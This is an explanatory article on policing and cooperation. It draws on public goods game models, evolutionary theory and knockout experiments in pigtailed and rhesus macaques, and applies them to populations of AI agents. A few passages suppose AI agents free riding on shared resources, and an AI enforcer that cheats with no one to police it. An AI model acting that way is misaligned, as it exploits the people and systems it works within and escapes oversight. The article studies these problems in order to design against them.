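# Can policing by a few agents stabilize cooperation in populations of AI systems?

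## What policing is and when a few enforcers can sustain cooperation

Policing is action by a third party, called an enforcer, that stops or penalizes conflict or cheating among others. An enforcer can be a person, an animal or an AI agent. Biologists have studied policing in monkeys and social insects, and economists have studied it in laboratory groups that share money. More recently, computer scientists have studied it in populations of language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools. Researchers in all three fields want to know whether a few enforcers can keep a much larger group cooperating. This matters for AI because developers now run agents in large groups, where an agent may score well by overusing a shared resource or leaving the work to others.

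### Policing, taking sides and peer punishment

Researchers define policing differently. Flack, de Waal and Krakauer (2005), who study animal societies, reserve the term for impartial monitoring and attempted control of other members' conflicts, where impartial means favouring neither side. Primatologists required impartiality because an animal that backs one combatant may be seeking something for itself, such as higher rank or a mate. Beisner and McCowan (2013), in *Policing in Nonhuman Primates*, think this excludes too much. A high-ranking monkey that ends a fight by backing an unrelated underdog has little rank to gain and no kin to protect, yet it may bring the group the same peace as an impartial intervener. The broader definition includes that monkey but excludes an ally who joins a fight to help a friend win, since the ally adds a combatant without stopping the fight.

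Researchers who study insect societies use "policing" even more broadly. In *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*, Ratnieks and Wenseleers apply it to behaviour that targets cheats, whether or not the cheats behave better afterwards, and reserve "punishment" for acts that deter. Honeybee workers that eat other workers' eggs are policing in this sense, even if no bee changes its behaviour as a result. An enforcer among AI agents could block a forbidden transfer, or it could fine the agent that attempted it to deter further attempts.

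In peer punishment, any member of a group may penalize any other. Most laboratory experiments on punishment have used this arrangement. It differs from policing by a few in who has the power to punish and who bears the burden of punishing.

### The public goods game

Economists study free riding with the public goods game, in which players pay into a pool that the experimenter multiplies and shares equally, whoever paid. A free rider takes the benefits without contributing. Each player's result for a round is:

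payoff = endowment − own contribution + (return per unit × total contributions) − any fine

Suppose five players have 10 points each, and every point contributed to a shared pool returns 0.5 points to each player. A contributed point then returns 2.5 points to the group but only half a point to the contributor. If everyone contributes everything, the pool holds 50 points and each player earns 25, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. If one player withholds all 10 points, the pool falls to 40 and each player receives 20 from it. The free rider also keeps the original 10 and ends with 30, while each contributor ends with 20. Withholding 10 points gains a player 5 points whatever the others do, because contributing them would return only 5.

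A fine above 5 therefore deters free riding if it is certain to be imposed. If the enforcer fines a free rider only half the time, the fine must exceed 10, at least for a player who cares only about average earnings. *Carrots vs. Sticks* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2017) gives the general rule that people comply when the cost of their effort is no more than the penalty times its probability. Mistakes weaken the threat further, because players gain less by contributing if they may be fined anyway. If the enforcer checks half the time and, in one check out of ten, mistakes a contributor for a free rider or vice versa, the paper's formula implies that the fine must exceed 12.5.

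### One enforcer among five players

Now suppose that one of the five is an enforcer who always contributes and can fine one member 6 points a round. If several members withhold, the enforcer fines one of them at random.

| Members who withhold | Expected fine for each | Average earnings of each withholder | What one of them would earn by contributing instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 25 |
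| 2 | 3 | 22 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 15 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 13.5 | 10 |

While everyone contributes, the enforcer has no one to fine. If only one member withholds, that member is certain to be fined and ends with 24 points instead of the 25 from contributing, so full cooperation is stable.

If the same players start with all four members withholding, the enforcer achieves almost nothing. One fine spread over four people comes to 1.5 points each, less than the 5 points each would lose by contributing. Cooperation also collapses if just two members withhold in the same round, through error or experiment. Each expects to lose only 3 points to the fine, so each does better by continuing to withhold. The other two members then do better by joining them. The group falls from 25 points each to an average of 13.5, and the enforcer, now the only contributor, earns 5.

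An enforcer strong enough to stabilize cooperation may still fail to create it. Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, illustrates this with a schoolteacher. In a quiet class she can give her full attention to one child who throws a spitball, but in an unruly class she is busy with a fight, and the children learn that they can get away with almost anything. The teacher and the children may be the same in both cases. A peaceful group with one enforcer is therefore weak evidence that the same enforcer could pacify a disorderly group.

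The same split appears in *First carrot, then stick* (Chen, Sasaki and colleagues, 2015), which presents a mathematical model where an institution has a fixed budget for incentives and successful strategies spread through the population. If the institution spends an intermediate budget on punishment, universal free riding and universal cooperation are both stable, and the starting point determines which one the population reaches. For groups of five and a shared pool that doubles contributions, the model's equations imply that a budget of 0.12 of a contribution per head protects full cooperation, while overturning universal free riding by punishment alone takes 0.6, five times as much.

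Reward works the opposite way from punishment. When cooperators are rare, each gets a large share of the budget, so cooperation can start, but each share shrinks as cooperators become more common. The best policy Chen and colleagues found is to reward first and switch to punishment later. The switch comes when half the population cooperates, if a unit of money changes behaviour equally well as reward or as punishment.

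Once people comply, a threat also uses far fewer resources than a reward. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2005) explain in *Carrots, Sticks and the Multiplication Effect* that an enforcer can reuse a threat that people obey, but has to hand out a promised reward each time someone earns it. Rewarding the four members of the example would take more than 5 points each, or over 20 points every round, whereas the enforcer never has to impose the 6-point fine if they all comply. In the paper's extreme case, a dictator with one bullet rules six billion people because nobody wants to be the target.

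The dictator's hold depends on the subjects' inability to agree, since they could easily disobey if they acted together. Players in a public goods game have less reason to conspire, because four members who agreed to withhold would average 13.5 points each instead of 25. A rule that served the enforcer but harmed the members would lack this protection against collusion.

Kleiman proposes that the enforcer can get the failed group to cooperate with the single fine it already has by announcing an order of priority. Suppose the enforcer announces that it will fine Ann if she withholds, whatever the others do. Withholding would then lose her 6 and contributing only 5, so she contributes. Bob, who is next in line, can see that Ann will contribute and that he is therefore certain to be fined if he withholds, so he contributes too. The same reasoning applies to each member down the list. Fining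 only the lowest contributor, a rule that experimenters have tried with human groups, also concentrates the threat. The argument requires members to believe the announcement and to expect one another to reason it through, which is a demanding assumption for a group in disorder. But it shows that the enforcer in the example fails partly because it chooses whom to fine at random.

### Who bears the cost of punishing

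The discussion so far has assumed that enforcers lose nothing by punishing. In most real settings, punishing takes effort and invites retaliation, while everyone in the group benefits from it. Members can therefore leave the burden of punishing free riders to others, which is called second-order free riding. Those who contribute but never punish do better than those who do both, so punishment should die out, and cooperation with it. Price et al. (2002) point out that punishing the non-punishers only moves the problem up a level, because someone must bear that burden too, and the same problem recurs at every further level.

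Peer punishment is fully exposed to this problem. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), a study in which language-model agents choose each round between a group with sanctions and a group without, describes the same dilemma, in which enforcement can raise cooperation but lowers the enforcing agent's own payoff. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), costly peer sanctions did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, although they often raise contributions among people. Retaliation does not seem to be the reason, because the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next stayed between −0.13 and +0.12. These results are somewhat uncertain because a parser converted the agents' free-text decisions into numbers. The experiment also does not show how the same agents would respond to a single enforcer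 with a settled role.

Giving the job to one enforcer removes the temptation to wait for somebody else to punish, but someone still has to pay the enforcer. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2011) compares peer punishers with players who pay into a punishment fund before the game starts, which it likens to paying for a police force. These players pay even when nobody cheats, but the fund exposes second-order free riders, who contribute to the public good but not to punishment. When everyone contributes to the public good, peer punishers have no way to spot a member who would never punish, whereas a fund shows who has not paid.

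In simulations with 100 players who copied whichever strategy earned the most, paying into the fund prevailed if those who didn't contribute to it were also fined. Without such fines, peer punishment prevailed, but cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Neither system emerged unless players could opt out of the game, which members of many real groups cannot do.

Ozono, Jin and colleagues (2016) tested a related arrangement with human players in *Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game*. Followers choose whether to fund one leader, who uses their money to punish. Others can then free ride on the followers who support the leader.

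### Frank's theory: why the strong do the policing

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, showed how policing can pay the individual that does it, even with no fee and no fund. In his model each member of a group spends resources on competing with its neighbours and on repressing competition among them. Its reproductive success is a product of three terms:

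success = (k − c·a − d·z) × [A + (1 − A)·z/Z] × [1 − (1 − A)·Z]

Here k is the member's resources, a is its investment in policing, and z is its investment in competing. Each unit of policing uses c resources, and each unit of competing uses d. A and Z are the group averages of a and z. The first term is what the member has left after policing and competing. The second is its share of the group's goods. Policing distributes a fraction A of them equally, and the rest goes to members in proportion to how hard they compete. The third is the total amount of those goods, which shrinks as the competition that policing does not suppress increases.

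In a group with no policing, equal resources and no direct cost of competing, selection pushes competitiveness to 1 − r, where r measures how closely a member's traits match the group's average. In a group of five unrelated members, r is one fifth because each member makes up a fifth of the group, and competition destroys four fifths of the stock. A rare individual that invests a little in policing gains if r is below 1 − c, where c is the cost of policing. In the group of five, this means any cost below 0.8. Policing therefore spreads most easily among members with little reason for restraint, because competition would otherwise destroy the largest share of their group's stock.

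When members differ in resources, a unit of policing still uses the same amount, c, from each of them. That amount is a smaller fraction of what a richer member has left, while the benefit raises everyone's success in the same proportion. Richer members therefore keep investing until all members have equal amounts left. Each member's investment then equals the group average plus 1/c times the amount by which its resources exceed the average.

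When policing takes few resources, dividing by c turns small advantages into large differences in behaviour. Frank's example sets c at 0.1 and gives half the group 7.5 percent more than the average and the other half 7.5 percent less. The advantage of 0.075 divided by 0.1 is 0.75, which here equals the average investment, so the richer half polices at twice the average rate and the poorer half does not police. Frank suspects that larger inequalities produce a cut-off below which nobody contributes, but says he has no formal proof.

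El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010), in *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, relaxed several of Frank's assumptions and found that policing evolves less easily than he had concluded. It is harder to evolve in large groups, and complete repression of cheating does not evolve unless policing repairs all the damage that cheating does. They also found that selection maintains policing more readily than it introduces it, much as the lone enforcer could maintain cooperation but not start it. These obstacles concern how policing could arise by natural selection. A developer can assign the role to an AI agent directly, though this does not by itself make the agent effective or honest.

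### Three questions for every case

In Frank's theory, an enforcer's power comes from surplus resources. In a monkey group, it may rest on social power, which is how much group members agree that an individual can successfully use force. In the five-player game, it comes from the rules, and among software agents it may come from permissions that a developer grants and can withdraw.

When the five-player group is at its best, the enforcer never fines anyone, so counting interventions could make the role look useless. Biologists have therefore studied what individuals do for a group through knockouts, in which they temporarily remove chosen members, most famously high-ranking male macaques. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, gives a reason to expect trouble after such a removal. Competitive tendencies can grow under policing because they do little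 damage, and he compares the members to deep-sea fish that burst when brought to the surface. The comparison holds best where competing does the competitor little harm. In the 1996 version, where that harm is substantial, heavy policing makes competition wasteful and the tendency declines.

Sigmund and colleagues set aside the question of who polices the enforcers, and the five-player example avoided it by assuming that the enforcer always contributes. If the enforcer withholds while the other four contribute, it earns 30 points instead of 25, and nobody can fine it. The other four still contribute, because any of them who also withheld would end with 19 points instead of 20.

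In *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World*, Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin (2012) define corruption as a state in which punishers cheat but their punishment still keeps others cooperating. In their model, small payments from cooperators to punishers can shift such a society toward honest punishment, which leaves its members better off, if both punishers and non-punishers face severe penalties for cheating. Punishers are penalized by other punishers, so a group with a single enforcer has no one to penalize that enforcer for cheating.

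## Pigtailed macaques: removing three dominant males from a group of 84

In 1998 Jessica Flack, a primate researcher at Emory University, spent 20 weeks recording fights, grooming and play in a group of 84 captive pigtailed macaques, a species of monkey. About once every two weeks she shut three dominant males indoors for the day and recorded how the others behaved without them. These males did most of the group's successful policing, so removing them tested whether a large group depends on a few enforcers. Flack published the results in 2005 and 2006 with David Krakauer, Frans de Waal and Michelle Girvan.

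The monkeys lived at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center near Lawrenceville, Georgia, in an outdoor compound of about 38 by 20 metres. The group had four adult males, 25 adult females, 19 subadults and 36 younger animals. Keepers removed males at puberty and brought in new adult males every few years, roughly as males leave and join groups in the wild. The three dominant males had arrived in 1996, two years before the study.

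### Who policed, and how

In 156 hours with every animal present, Flack recorded 1,111 conflicts, about seven an hour. Half lasted 15 seconds or less. Other monkeys often intervened, usually to back one side. *Social Structure, Robustness, and Policing Cost in a Cognitively Sophisticated Species* (Flack, de Waal and Krakauer, 2005) reports 1,135 interventions in which an adult or subadult took sides and 447 impartial ones.

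An impartial intervener threatened both combatants at once, stood midway between them, or only walked up to within a few metres. Flack counted an intervention as a success if, within five seconds, the fighting stopped for at least two minutes or became milder and stayed that way. The combatants also had to react to the intervener, at least by looking at it. By this standard, 189 of the 447 impartial interventions (42 percent) succeeded, and the quietest ones worked best. Many fights were short, so some of these might have ended anyway, and Flack had no matched set of fights without an intervener for comparison.

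Four animals accounted for 138 of the 189 successes, an average of 34.5 each: the alpha male, the beta male, the delta male (third among the males and fourth in the whole group) and the alpha female. The paper gives an average of 5.8 successes for the other 44 animals, but that cannot be right if only 51 successes remain, little more than one each. The 5.8 is probably their average number of attempts. The alpha male had by far the most successes, with 85 in about 100 attempts. Excluding his interventions, the group's success rate drops from 42 to 30 percent.

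The four were not protecting relatives, since 98.5 percent of their policing was in fights between animals unrelated to them. They successfully policed at most 17 percent of conflicts, and fewer if some of their successes came in the same conflict.

### Measuring power from signals

A pigtailed macaque silently bares its teeth at another to show that it accepts a lower rank. Within any pair, the same animal almost always gives this signal, and that animal usually yields when the two come into conflict. Flack counted 1,218 of these signals, including only those given in peaceful moments by an animal that was looking at the receiver and not otherwise cowering or retreating. A signal given during a fight might only mean that the sender wants the fight to stop.

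She used the signals to measure social power, which depends on agreement across the group. An animal's score is the number of signals it received multiplied by a measure of how evenly they came from different senders:

power = T × H, where H = −Σ r log r

T is the total number of signals, and r is the share from each sender. H is Shannon's measure of information, which is zero when every signal comes from one sender and rises as more senders contribute equally. A monkey that receives signals from only one companion therefore has a power score of 0, however many it receives. If it receives 40 signals equally from 10 companions, H is 2.3 with natural logarithms and the score is 40 × 2.3, or 92. If the 40 signals come equally from 20 companions, the score is 120.

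The average score was 81, and the alpha male's was 1,101. Most animals had similar, low scores and a few had far higher ones, roughly following a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the scores form a bell curve. *The Immuno-Dynamics of Conflict Intervention in Social Systems* (Krakauer, Page and Flack, 2011), a later analysis of the same group, calculates that the three males had about 24, 9 and 8 times the average power of the other animals.

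Power also predicted who policed, accounting for 47 percent of the variation in how often individuals intervened impartially. Adding the size of an animal's family raised this only to 48 percent, which is evidence against the idea that monkeys police mainly to keep peace among their kin.

Krakauer and colleagues compare the signals to votes, because they in effect decide whether the group has a police force and who serves in it. The comparison is limited because a monkey signals to concede a fight it has learned it would probably lose, whether or not the other animal polices well. The monkeys also have no obvious way to dismiss a strong animal that polices badly. Unlike the human players who pay into a punishment fund, the group needs no tax to support its enforcers.

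### Why very unequal power makes policing cheap

Flack and colleagues argue that an animal's risk of being attacked when it approaches a fight depends on how strong the combatants think it is. Fighting back may be worthwhile if the intervener is only slightly stronger than they are, but they do better to stop if it is much stronger. In a fight with several participants, all of them have to see the intervener as stronger, so agreement across the group matters more than the outcome of any single rivalry.

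This differs from Frank's theory, in which a unit of policing burdens every member equally. Among the macaques, the burden of each unit seems to fall as the gap in power widens.

The counts of retaliation fit the argument. Combatants responded aggressively to 37 of the 447 impartial interventions, or 8 percent, compared with 14 percent of the interventions that took sides. Only four of 1,582 interventions of either kind led to severe bites that caused injury. The average individual met aggression in about 15 percent of its impartial interventions. At that rate, the alpha male would have faced about 15 aggressive responses, but Flack saw none.

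The statistical link between power and cost is tentative because it depends on a few animals. Among the 12 animals with above-average power, power explained 93 percent of the variation in cost and 96 percent of the variation in effectiveness. Among the 33 below the average, it explained almost none of the variation in cost and 12 percent of the variation in effectiveness. The paper acknowledges that the alpha male had a very large influence on the lines fitted to the 12 points.

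The cost score is the aggression an animal received minus what an average intervener would have received over the same number of interventions, so it also depends on how often the animal intervened. A monkey that is never attacked scores about −0.3 after one intervention and about −30 after a hundred. The alpha male's score of −30 therefore partly reflects how often he intervened. The 2011 analysis used rank correlations, which limit the influence of one extreme animal, and found weaker correlations of −0.26 between power and cost and 0.34 between power and effectiveness. Power did not significantly change the cost or success of friendly interventions, in which an animal calms one combatant by grooming it or smacking its lips.

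Flack and colleagues also built a model of how inequality affects the harm done by fighting. Two animals are less likely to fight the wider the gap in power between them, but a fight across a wide gap does more damage. An intervener at the 99th percentile of power then tries to stop the fight, and its chance of success is

probability of success = 1 − e^(−r × gap)

The gap is how much more powerful the intervener is than the stronger combatant, and r sets how strongly the animals respond to it. When r is 1, an intervener succeeds 18 percent of the time with a gap of 0.2 and 95 percent of the time with a gap of 3.

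As power becomes more unequal, the average harm from conflict first rises and then falls. Moderate inequality is worst because fights do more damage but are not yet rare, and nobody is strong enough to stop them reliably. Policing keeps harm low only when power is very unequal, so in a group that starts out fairly equal, harm might have to rise before it falls. The model assumes that a wider gap in power makes policing more successful, so it does not test that idea.

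If the argument is right, policing by a few should be rare among primates. Flack and colleagues point to rhesus and long-tailed macaques, where power seems more evenly spread and high-ranking interveners often make fights worse.

### How the removals worked

Flack removed the alpha, beta and delta males together on a randomly chosen day every two weeks, about ten times in all. She and an assistant walked into the compound and pointed at each male in turn until he ran indoors. The males stayed indoors for ten hours. They could still see and hear the rest of the group and had limited physical contact through a gap beside the door, but they could not reach a fight.

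Observation began two hours after the removal, to let the disturbance die down, and lasted eight hours. This produced 78 hours of data to compare with the 156 hours from days when the whole group was together. Because the two kinds of day alternated over the same 20 weeks, changes in weather or activity at the centre should have affected both about equally.

The removals were short because a longer absence might have started a contest for the vacant ranks, Flack told Scientific American (*Monkey Police Provide Social Stability*). The alpha female also policed, but she stayed in the compound because the female hierarchy depends on alliances among females, and removing her might have upset it. The experiment therefore removed most, but not all, of the group's effective policing.

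*Robustness mechanisms in primate societies* (Flack, Krakauer and de Waal, 2005) sets out four possible outcomes of removing the males. The group might not change, or other monkeys might take over the policing. The group might shift towards the habits of rhesus macaques, with more aggression and more interventions on behalf of kin. Or it might become less stable, with more aggression and less friendly contact but no new way of handling conflict.

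### Fiercer fights and less reconciliation

The results came closest to the last of these outcomes. The first two rows of the table are hourly totals for the whole group. The other rows are averages for the remaining 45 adults and subadults, each compared with its own behaviour on normal days.

| Measure | Males present | Males removed |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per hour | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Aggressive pairings per hour | 15.4 | 17.0 |
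| Rate of one-on-one aggression | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rate of aggression by interveners (log scale) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Intensity of aggression by interveners | 3.13 | 3.57 |
| Intensity of aggression redirected at bystanders | 2.47 | 3.08 |
| Rate of joining another intervener's attack (log scale) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Share of conflicts followed by friendly contact | 25% | 17% |
| Rate of grooming received | 0.06 | 0.05 |

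An aggressive pairing is one animal threatening or attacking another, and a single conflict can contain several. The changes in the lower six rows were all statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but the rise in one-on-one aggression was not.

With the three males removed, fights became fiercer and drew in more animals. Interveners attacked more often and more severely, and were more likely to join an attack that another intervener had begun. Biting increased, with 26 of the 45 animals biting more often and 16 less often. Reconciliation, the friendly contact that helps former opponents repair their relationship, changed more than any other friendly behaviour. It followed a quarter of conflicts on normal days and about a sixth when the males were away. Play also declined.

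The evidence that policing prevents fights from starting is much weaker than the evidence that it keeps them from spreading and escalating. Flack and colleagues conclude that policing does prevent fights, but conflicts per hour rose by only about 3 percent when the three males were removed. The totals for normal days include conflicts involving those males, so the increase among the other animals was probably somewhat larger.

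The other monkeys did not take over the removed males' policing. The share of their interventions that calmed a fight was 28 percent on normal days and 24 percent during the removals, a difference that could easily be chance. They also did not favour their relatives significantly more often, as they would have if they had shifted towards rhesus habits. There may have been small changes that a group of 45 is too small to reveal.

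A struggle for the vacant ranks does not seem to explain the trouble either. It should lead lower-ranking animals to challenge higher-ranking ones, but 30 of the 45 attacked their superiors less often during the removals and only four attacked them more often. Victims also fought back about as often as before.

### Grooming, play and the shape of the group

*Policing stabilizes construction of social niches in primates* (Flack, Girvan and colleagues, 2006) used the same removals to examine whom the monkeys spent time with. Every 15 minutes, Flack recorded which monkeys were grooming, playing, sitting in contact or sitting within arm's reach of each other. For each activity, the researchers drew a network with a line between any two monkeys seen doing it together. Longer observation would reveal more partners, so they used the same number of these scans, 235, from each condition.

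Removing three animals changes a network even if the others behave as before. A female who groomed with 12 partners, including all three males, would have nine left. To allow for this, the researchers deleted the males from the records of normal days and compared that reduced network with the one they observed when the males were physically removed. Any remaining difference must come from a change in how the others behaved.

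The simplest measure was degree, an animal's number of partners. Another was clustering, the chance that two of an animal's partners are also partners of each other. For example, if a monkey has four grooming partners, they form six pairs. If three of those pairs groom each other, the monkey's clustering is 0.5. High clustering suggests a group divided into cliques.

| Network | Partners, males deleted from records | Partners, males removed | Clustering, males deleted from records | Clustering, males removed |
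|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | 10.6 | 9.3 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Play | 3.6 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Sitting in contact | 14.9 | 14.8 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sitting within reach | 24.2 | 25.0 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The average monkey lost 12 percent of its grooming partners and 31 percent of its play partners, both statistically significant drops. The number of companions it sat with stayed about the same. Clustering rose significantly in only one of the four networks, sitting within reach, and by only 0.03. It fell slightly in the other three. The paper's description of a society breaking into cliques therefore rests on that one small increase.

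Reach is the share of the group made up of an animal's partners and their partners. It fell from 90 to 79 percent in the grooming network and from 20 to 11 percent in the play network. Most of that fall follows from animals having fewer partners. When the researchers randomly rewired each network but kept every animal's number of partners the same, reach fell from 93 to 83 percent for grooming and from 22 to 15 percent for play. That leaves only one or two percentage points to attribute to the choice of partners.

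The last measure was assortativity, the tendency of animals to associate with others that have a similar number of partners. With the three males removed, it was higher in the grooming, play and contact-sitting networks, so well-connected and poorly connected monkeys mixed less. Flack and colleagues see this as a partial recovery, because animals in similar positions may find it easier to cooperate, though with a narrower range of partners.

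### Stopping fights and making it safe to mix

Policing directly stopped few fights. The 189 successful interventions on normal days amount to little more than one an hour in a compound of 84 animals. Yet the males' absence changed grooming and play, which happen mostly outside fights. Flack and colleagues call this an indirect effect and suggest that the mere presence of policers changes how willing the others are to interact.

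They explain this by how friendly and hostile behaviour spread. If A grooms B, B may then groom C. But if X attacks A, B may come to A's aid and C to B's, so a monkey with many partners is also more likely to be pulled into other animals' fights. Having many partners is fairly safe while policers can stop fights from spreading, but without policers it makes sense to play and groom with fewer animals. The rise in joint attacks and the loss of partners both fit this account. Reach changed only slightly beyond what having fewer partners would cause, so those changes add little support.

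A simpler explanation is that fiercer fights left the monkeys less calm time for grooming and play, without making any of them more cautious. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because removing the males took away both their interventions and their presence in the compound. But the group could still see and hear the males indoors, and this wasn't enough to keep the group as it had been, so the males' ability to reach a fight probably mattered.

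A cleaner test would leave the enforcers in place and secretly remove their ability to intervene. That is hardly possible with monkeys, but a developer could do it with an AI enforcer by switching off its permissions without telling the other agents. If those agents kept cooperating, the expectation of enforcement would be enough to sustain cooperation, at least until they discovered the change.

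### What else the removals took away

Removing the three males left the group with one adult male and 25 adult females, so the changes could have followed from the loss of dominant males in general rather than the loss of policing. Flack and colleagues checked whether the three had another special role. They did not receive unusual amounts of grooming, and they did not link animals that would otherwise have been poorly connected. These checks make it less likely that the changes came from losing three popular companions, but they do not cover everything a dominant male might do, such as intimidating rivals outside fights.

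The ideal comparison would have been to remove three equally powerful males that did not police, but this group had none because power and effective policing were so closely correlated. Flack and colleagues cite studies from the 1970s in which aggression rose after researchers removed alpha males, but not after they removed middle-ranking animals. Those studies are further evidence that top-ranking males matter, but they don't show that policing is the reason.

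The only control removal in Flack's study was unplanned. Late in the study, vets permanently removed a sick, low-ranking female who did no effective policing. Aggression did not rise, reconciliation did not fall, and the others kept about as many grooming and play partners as before, which suggests that the main effects of removing the males did not come simply from losing a group member. But clustering among animals sitting within reach rose from 0.55 to 0.58 after she left, the same increase that followed the removal of the males, so the one significant result on clustering is poor evidence about policing.

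Her removal was also a weak comparison for the males' removal, because it involved one female instead of three males and was permanent instead of short and repeated. The weather was cooler after she left, averaging 77.5°F compared with 94°F before.

Two other features of the design make the results less certain than their p-values suggest. The statistical tests treat the 45 monkeys as separate cases, but they lived together and fought one another, so one afternoon of fighting could affect many scores at once. The real repetitions of the experiment are the roughly ten removal days, all in a single group. Flack also recorded the behaviour herself and knew when the males were missing, which could have influenced close judgments, such as how severe an attack was.

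Keeping the removals short made a rank contest less likely, but it also limited the results to the first day without policers. Flack and colleagues say they do not know whether a longer absence would have led the group to adjust, reorganize itself or split.

### Later evidence

The later papers on these monkeys, the 2011 analysis and *Control of finite critical behaviour in a small-scale social system* (2017), used the 1998 observations, so they are not replications. *Detecting Instability in Animal Social Networks*, a study of rhesus macaques, accepts the finding but suggests that it may hold only in societies where power is similarly skewed.

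Studies of baboons give less support to the wider claim that groups depend on their top males. *Knockouts of high-ranking males have limited impact on baboon social networks* (2015) followed wild females through 29 deaths or departures of alpha or beta males, and found that their number of grooming partners fell only slightly and recovered by the second month. *The effects of alpha male removal on the social behavior* (Orient and Guillén-Salazar, 2021) found that captive female olive baboons generally became friendlier and more tolerant after a male was removed. Neither result directly contradicts the macaque experiment, because effective policing appears to be rare in baboon groups with several males, so the males these groups lost may not have been policing them.

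## Rhesus macaques and chimpanzees: interveners who take sides and interveners who do not

Flack and her colleagues expected little policing among rhesus macaques because power seemed too evenly spread among them. Brianne Beisner and Brenda McCowan studied seven captive groups of 108 to 197 rhesus macaques and found that high-ranking animals did police. But impartial intervention was fairly rare, so they asked whether some monkeys that took sides were also policing.

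### Sorting interventions by who gained from them

Beisner and McCowan tested whether animals that take sides benefit from doing so, rather than assuming it in the definition of policing. An intervener might benefit by helping a relative, keeping down a rival, winning a mate or supporting a grooming partner.

Observers recorded 17,989 conflicts in 1,500 hours between June 2008 and December 2009. Beisner and McCowan sorted the interventions by whether the intervener took sides, whom it backed and how many animals were fighting.

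| Intervention | Two-animal fights | Larger fights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | | | 440 |
| Backing an unrelated lower-ranking animal | 271 | 510 | 781 |
| Backing an unrelated higher-ranking animal | 495 | 967 | 1,462 |
| Backing a lower-ranking relative | 556 | 613 | 1,169 |
| Backing a higher-ranking relative | 420 | 773 | 1,193 |

These add up to 5,045, but the paper gives a total of 5,485, apparently because it counts the 440 impartial interventions twice. Based on the lower total, 9 percent of interventions were impartial, compared with 28 percent in Flack's group of pigtailed macaques.

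Most monkeys that backed an unrelated lower-ranking animal had little obvious to gain. In 637 of the 781 cases, the intervener already clearly outranked the animal it opposed, and in 70 percent of cases, observers never saw it groom the animal it helped. However, monkeys that gave this help in two-animal fights during the mating season were more likely to mate with the animal they had helped. After excluding every case with a possible private gain, Beisner and McCowan counted 575 side-taking interventions and 194 impartial ones as policing, so by their definition about three quarters of rhesus policing involves taking sides.

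### Which interventions went with less violence

An intervention counted as successful if the animals it targeted stopped fighting within five seconds. The paper compares the seven groups, relating how often each type of intervention succeeded to three measures of trouble: severe aggression, wounds that needed hospital treatment, and permanent removals of animals that kept attacking others or being attacked. It does not give the success rate of each type.

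| Measure | Lower where these succeeded more often | Higher where these succeeded more often |
|---|---|---|
| Severe aggression | Backing unrelated animals in larger fights | Backing relatives in two-animal fights |
| Wounds | Impartial intervention in larger fights | Backing higher-ranking relatives |
| Permanent removals | Backing unrelated lower-ranking animals | Backing higher-ranking animals in two-animal fights |

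The right-hand column is easy to explain. A monkey that helps a relative against a higher-ranking opponent may prolong a fight that the relative would otherwise have given up. Monkeys that backed the higher-ranking animal in a two-animal fight usually helped one that did not need it. In 86 percent of cases, that animal had started the fight and outranked its opponent by at least ten places.

The left-hand column is weaker evidence for policing by taking sides than the paper suggests. The result on severe aggression covers all support for unrelated animals in larger fights, and 967 of those 1,477 interventions backed the higher-ranking animal, so it doesn't show that defending the weaker side calms a group. The result on removals concerns lower-ranking animals, but there were only 32 removals, and they depended on the judgment of vets and keepers.

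All three results also come from seven data points, with predictors chosen from a long list of candidates. The model for wounds implies a 45-fold difference between the groups with the most and least successful impartial intervention, but the actual wounding rates differed only about sevenfold. The causation could be reversed, since fights may be easier to stop in a group that is already calm.

### Who had power, and whether it predicted policing

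Rhesus monkeys, like pigtailed macaques, silently bare their teeth to signal that they accept a lower rank. In *Social power, conflict policing, and the role of subordination signals* (2016), Beisner, Hannibal and colleagues used these signals to map power among the adults of the same seven groups. They recorded between 155 and 420 peaceful signals in each group, drew an arrow from each sender to its receiver, and traced paths of up to four arrows. If C signals to B and B signals to A, a path leads from C to A even if nobody saw C signal to A.

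None of the seven networks contained a loop, in which following the arrows would lead back to the starting animal. In six of the seven groups, pairs joined only by an indirect path had dominance relationships about as clear as those of pairs that signalled directly. The researchers suggest that monkeys learn their rank partly by watching others, though they concede that their data cannot confirm this.

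They scored power in two ways. Direct power is Shannon's measure, H, without Flack's multiplication by the total number of signals. Cumulative power also counts indirect paths. Suppose ten monkeys signal to B, and only B signals to A. A has no direct power because all the signals it receives come from one sender, but its cumulative score reflects all eleven animals below it. On both measures, most adults had little or no power and a few had a great deal, contrary to what Flack and her colleagues had expected of rhesus groups.

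More powerful animals intervened impartially more often in six of the seven groups, and backed unrelated lower-ranking animals more often in five. In the exceptions, dominance rank predicted these interventions better than power did. The alpha male was the most active policer in three groups, where he did up to a third of all the policing. In the other four, two to five animals together did 35 to 45 percent of it.

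These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. In *Network Stability Is a Balancing Act of Personality, Power, and Conflict Dynamics*, McCowan, Beisner and colleagues (2011) analysed success among 322 adults from the same groups. They found that power predicted success even after allowing for rank, sex and grooming ties. But their success score multiplies an animal's success rate by its number of successes, so it partly measures activity. A monkey that stops 10 fights in 20 attempts scores 5, while one that stops 2 in 2 scores only 2. Groups with more successful intervention also had fewer wounds, but groups with higher average power did not have more successful intervention.

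Power alone did not make a monkey good at policing. Two observers rated the personalities of 60 high-ranking monkeys. Excitable animals received many signals but were no more likely to intervene, whereas calm males with high power were the most successful interveners. McCowan and colleagues suggest that monkeys signal to excitable animals to avoid unpredictable attacks. If so, an animal can have a high power score because others fear it, even if it does not police conflicts.

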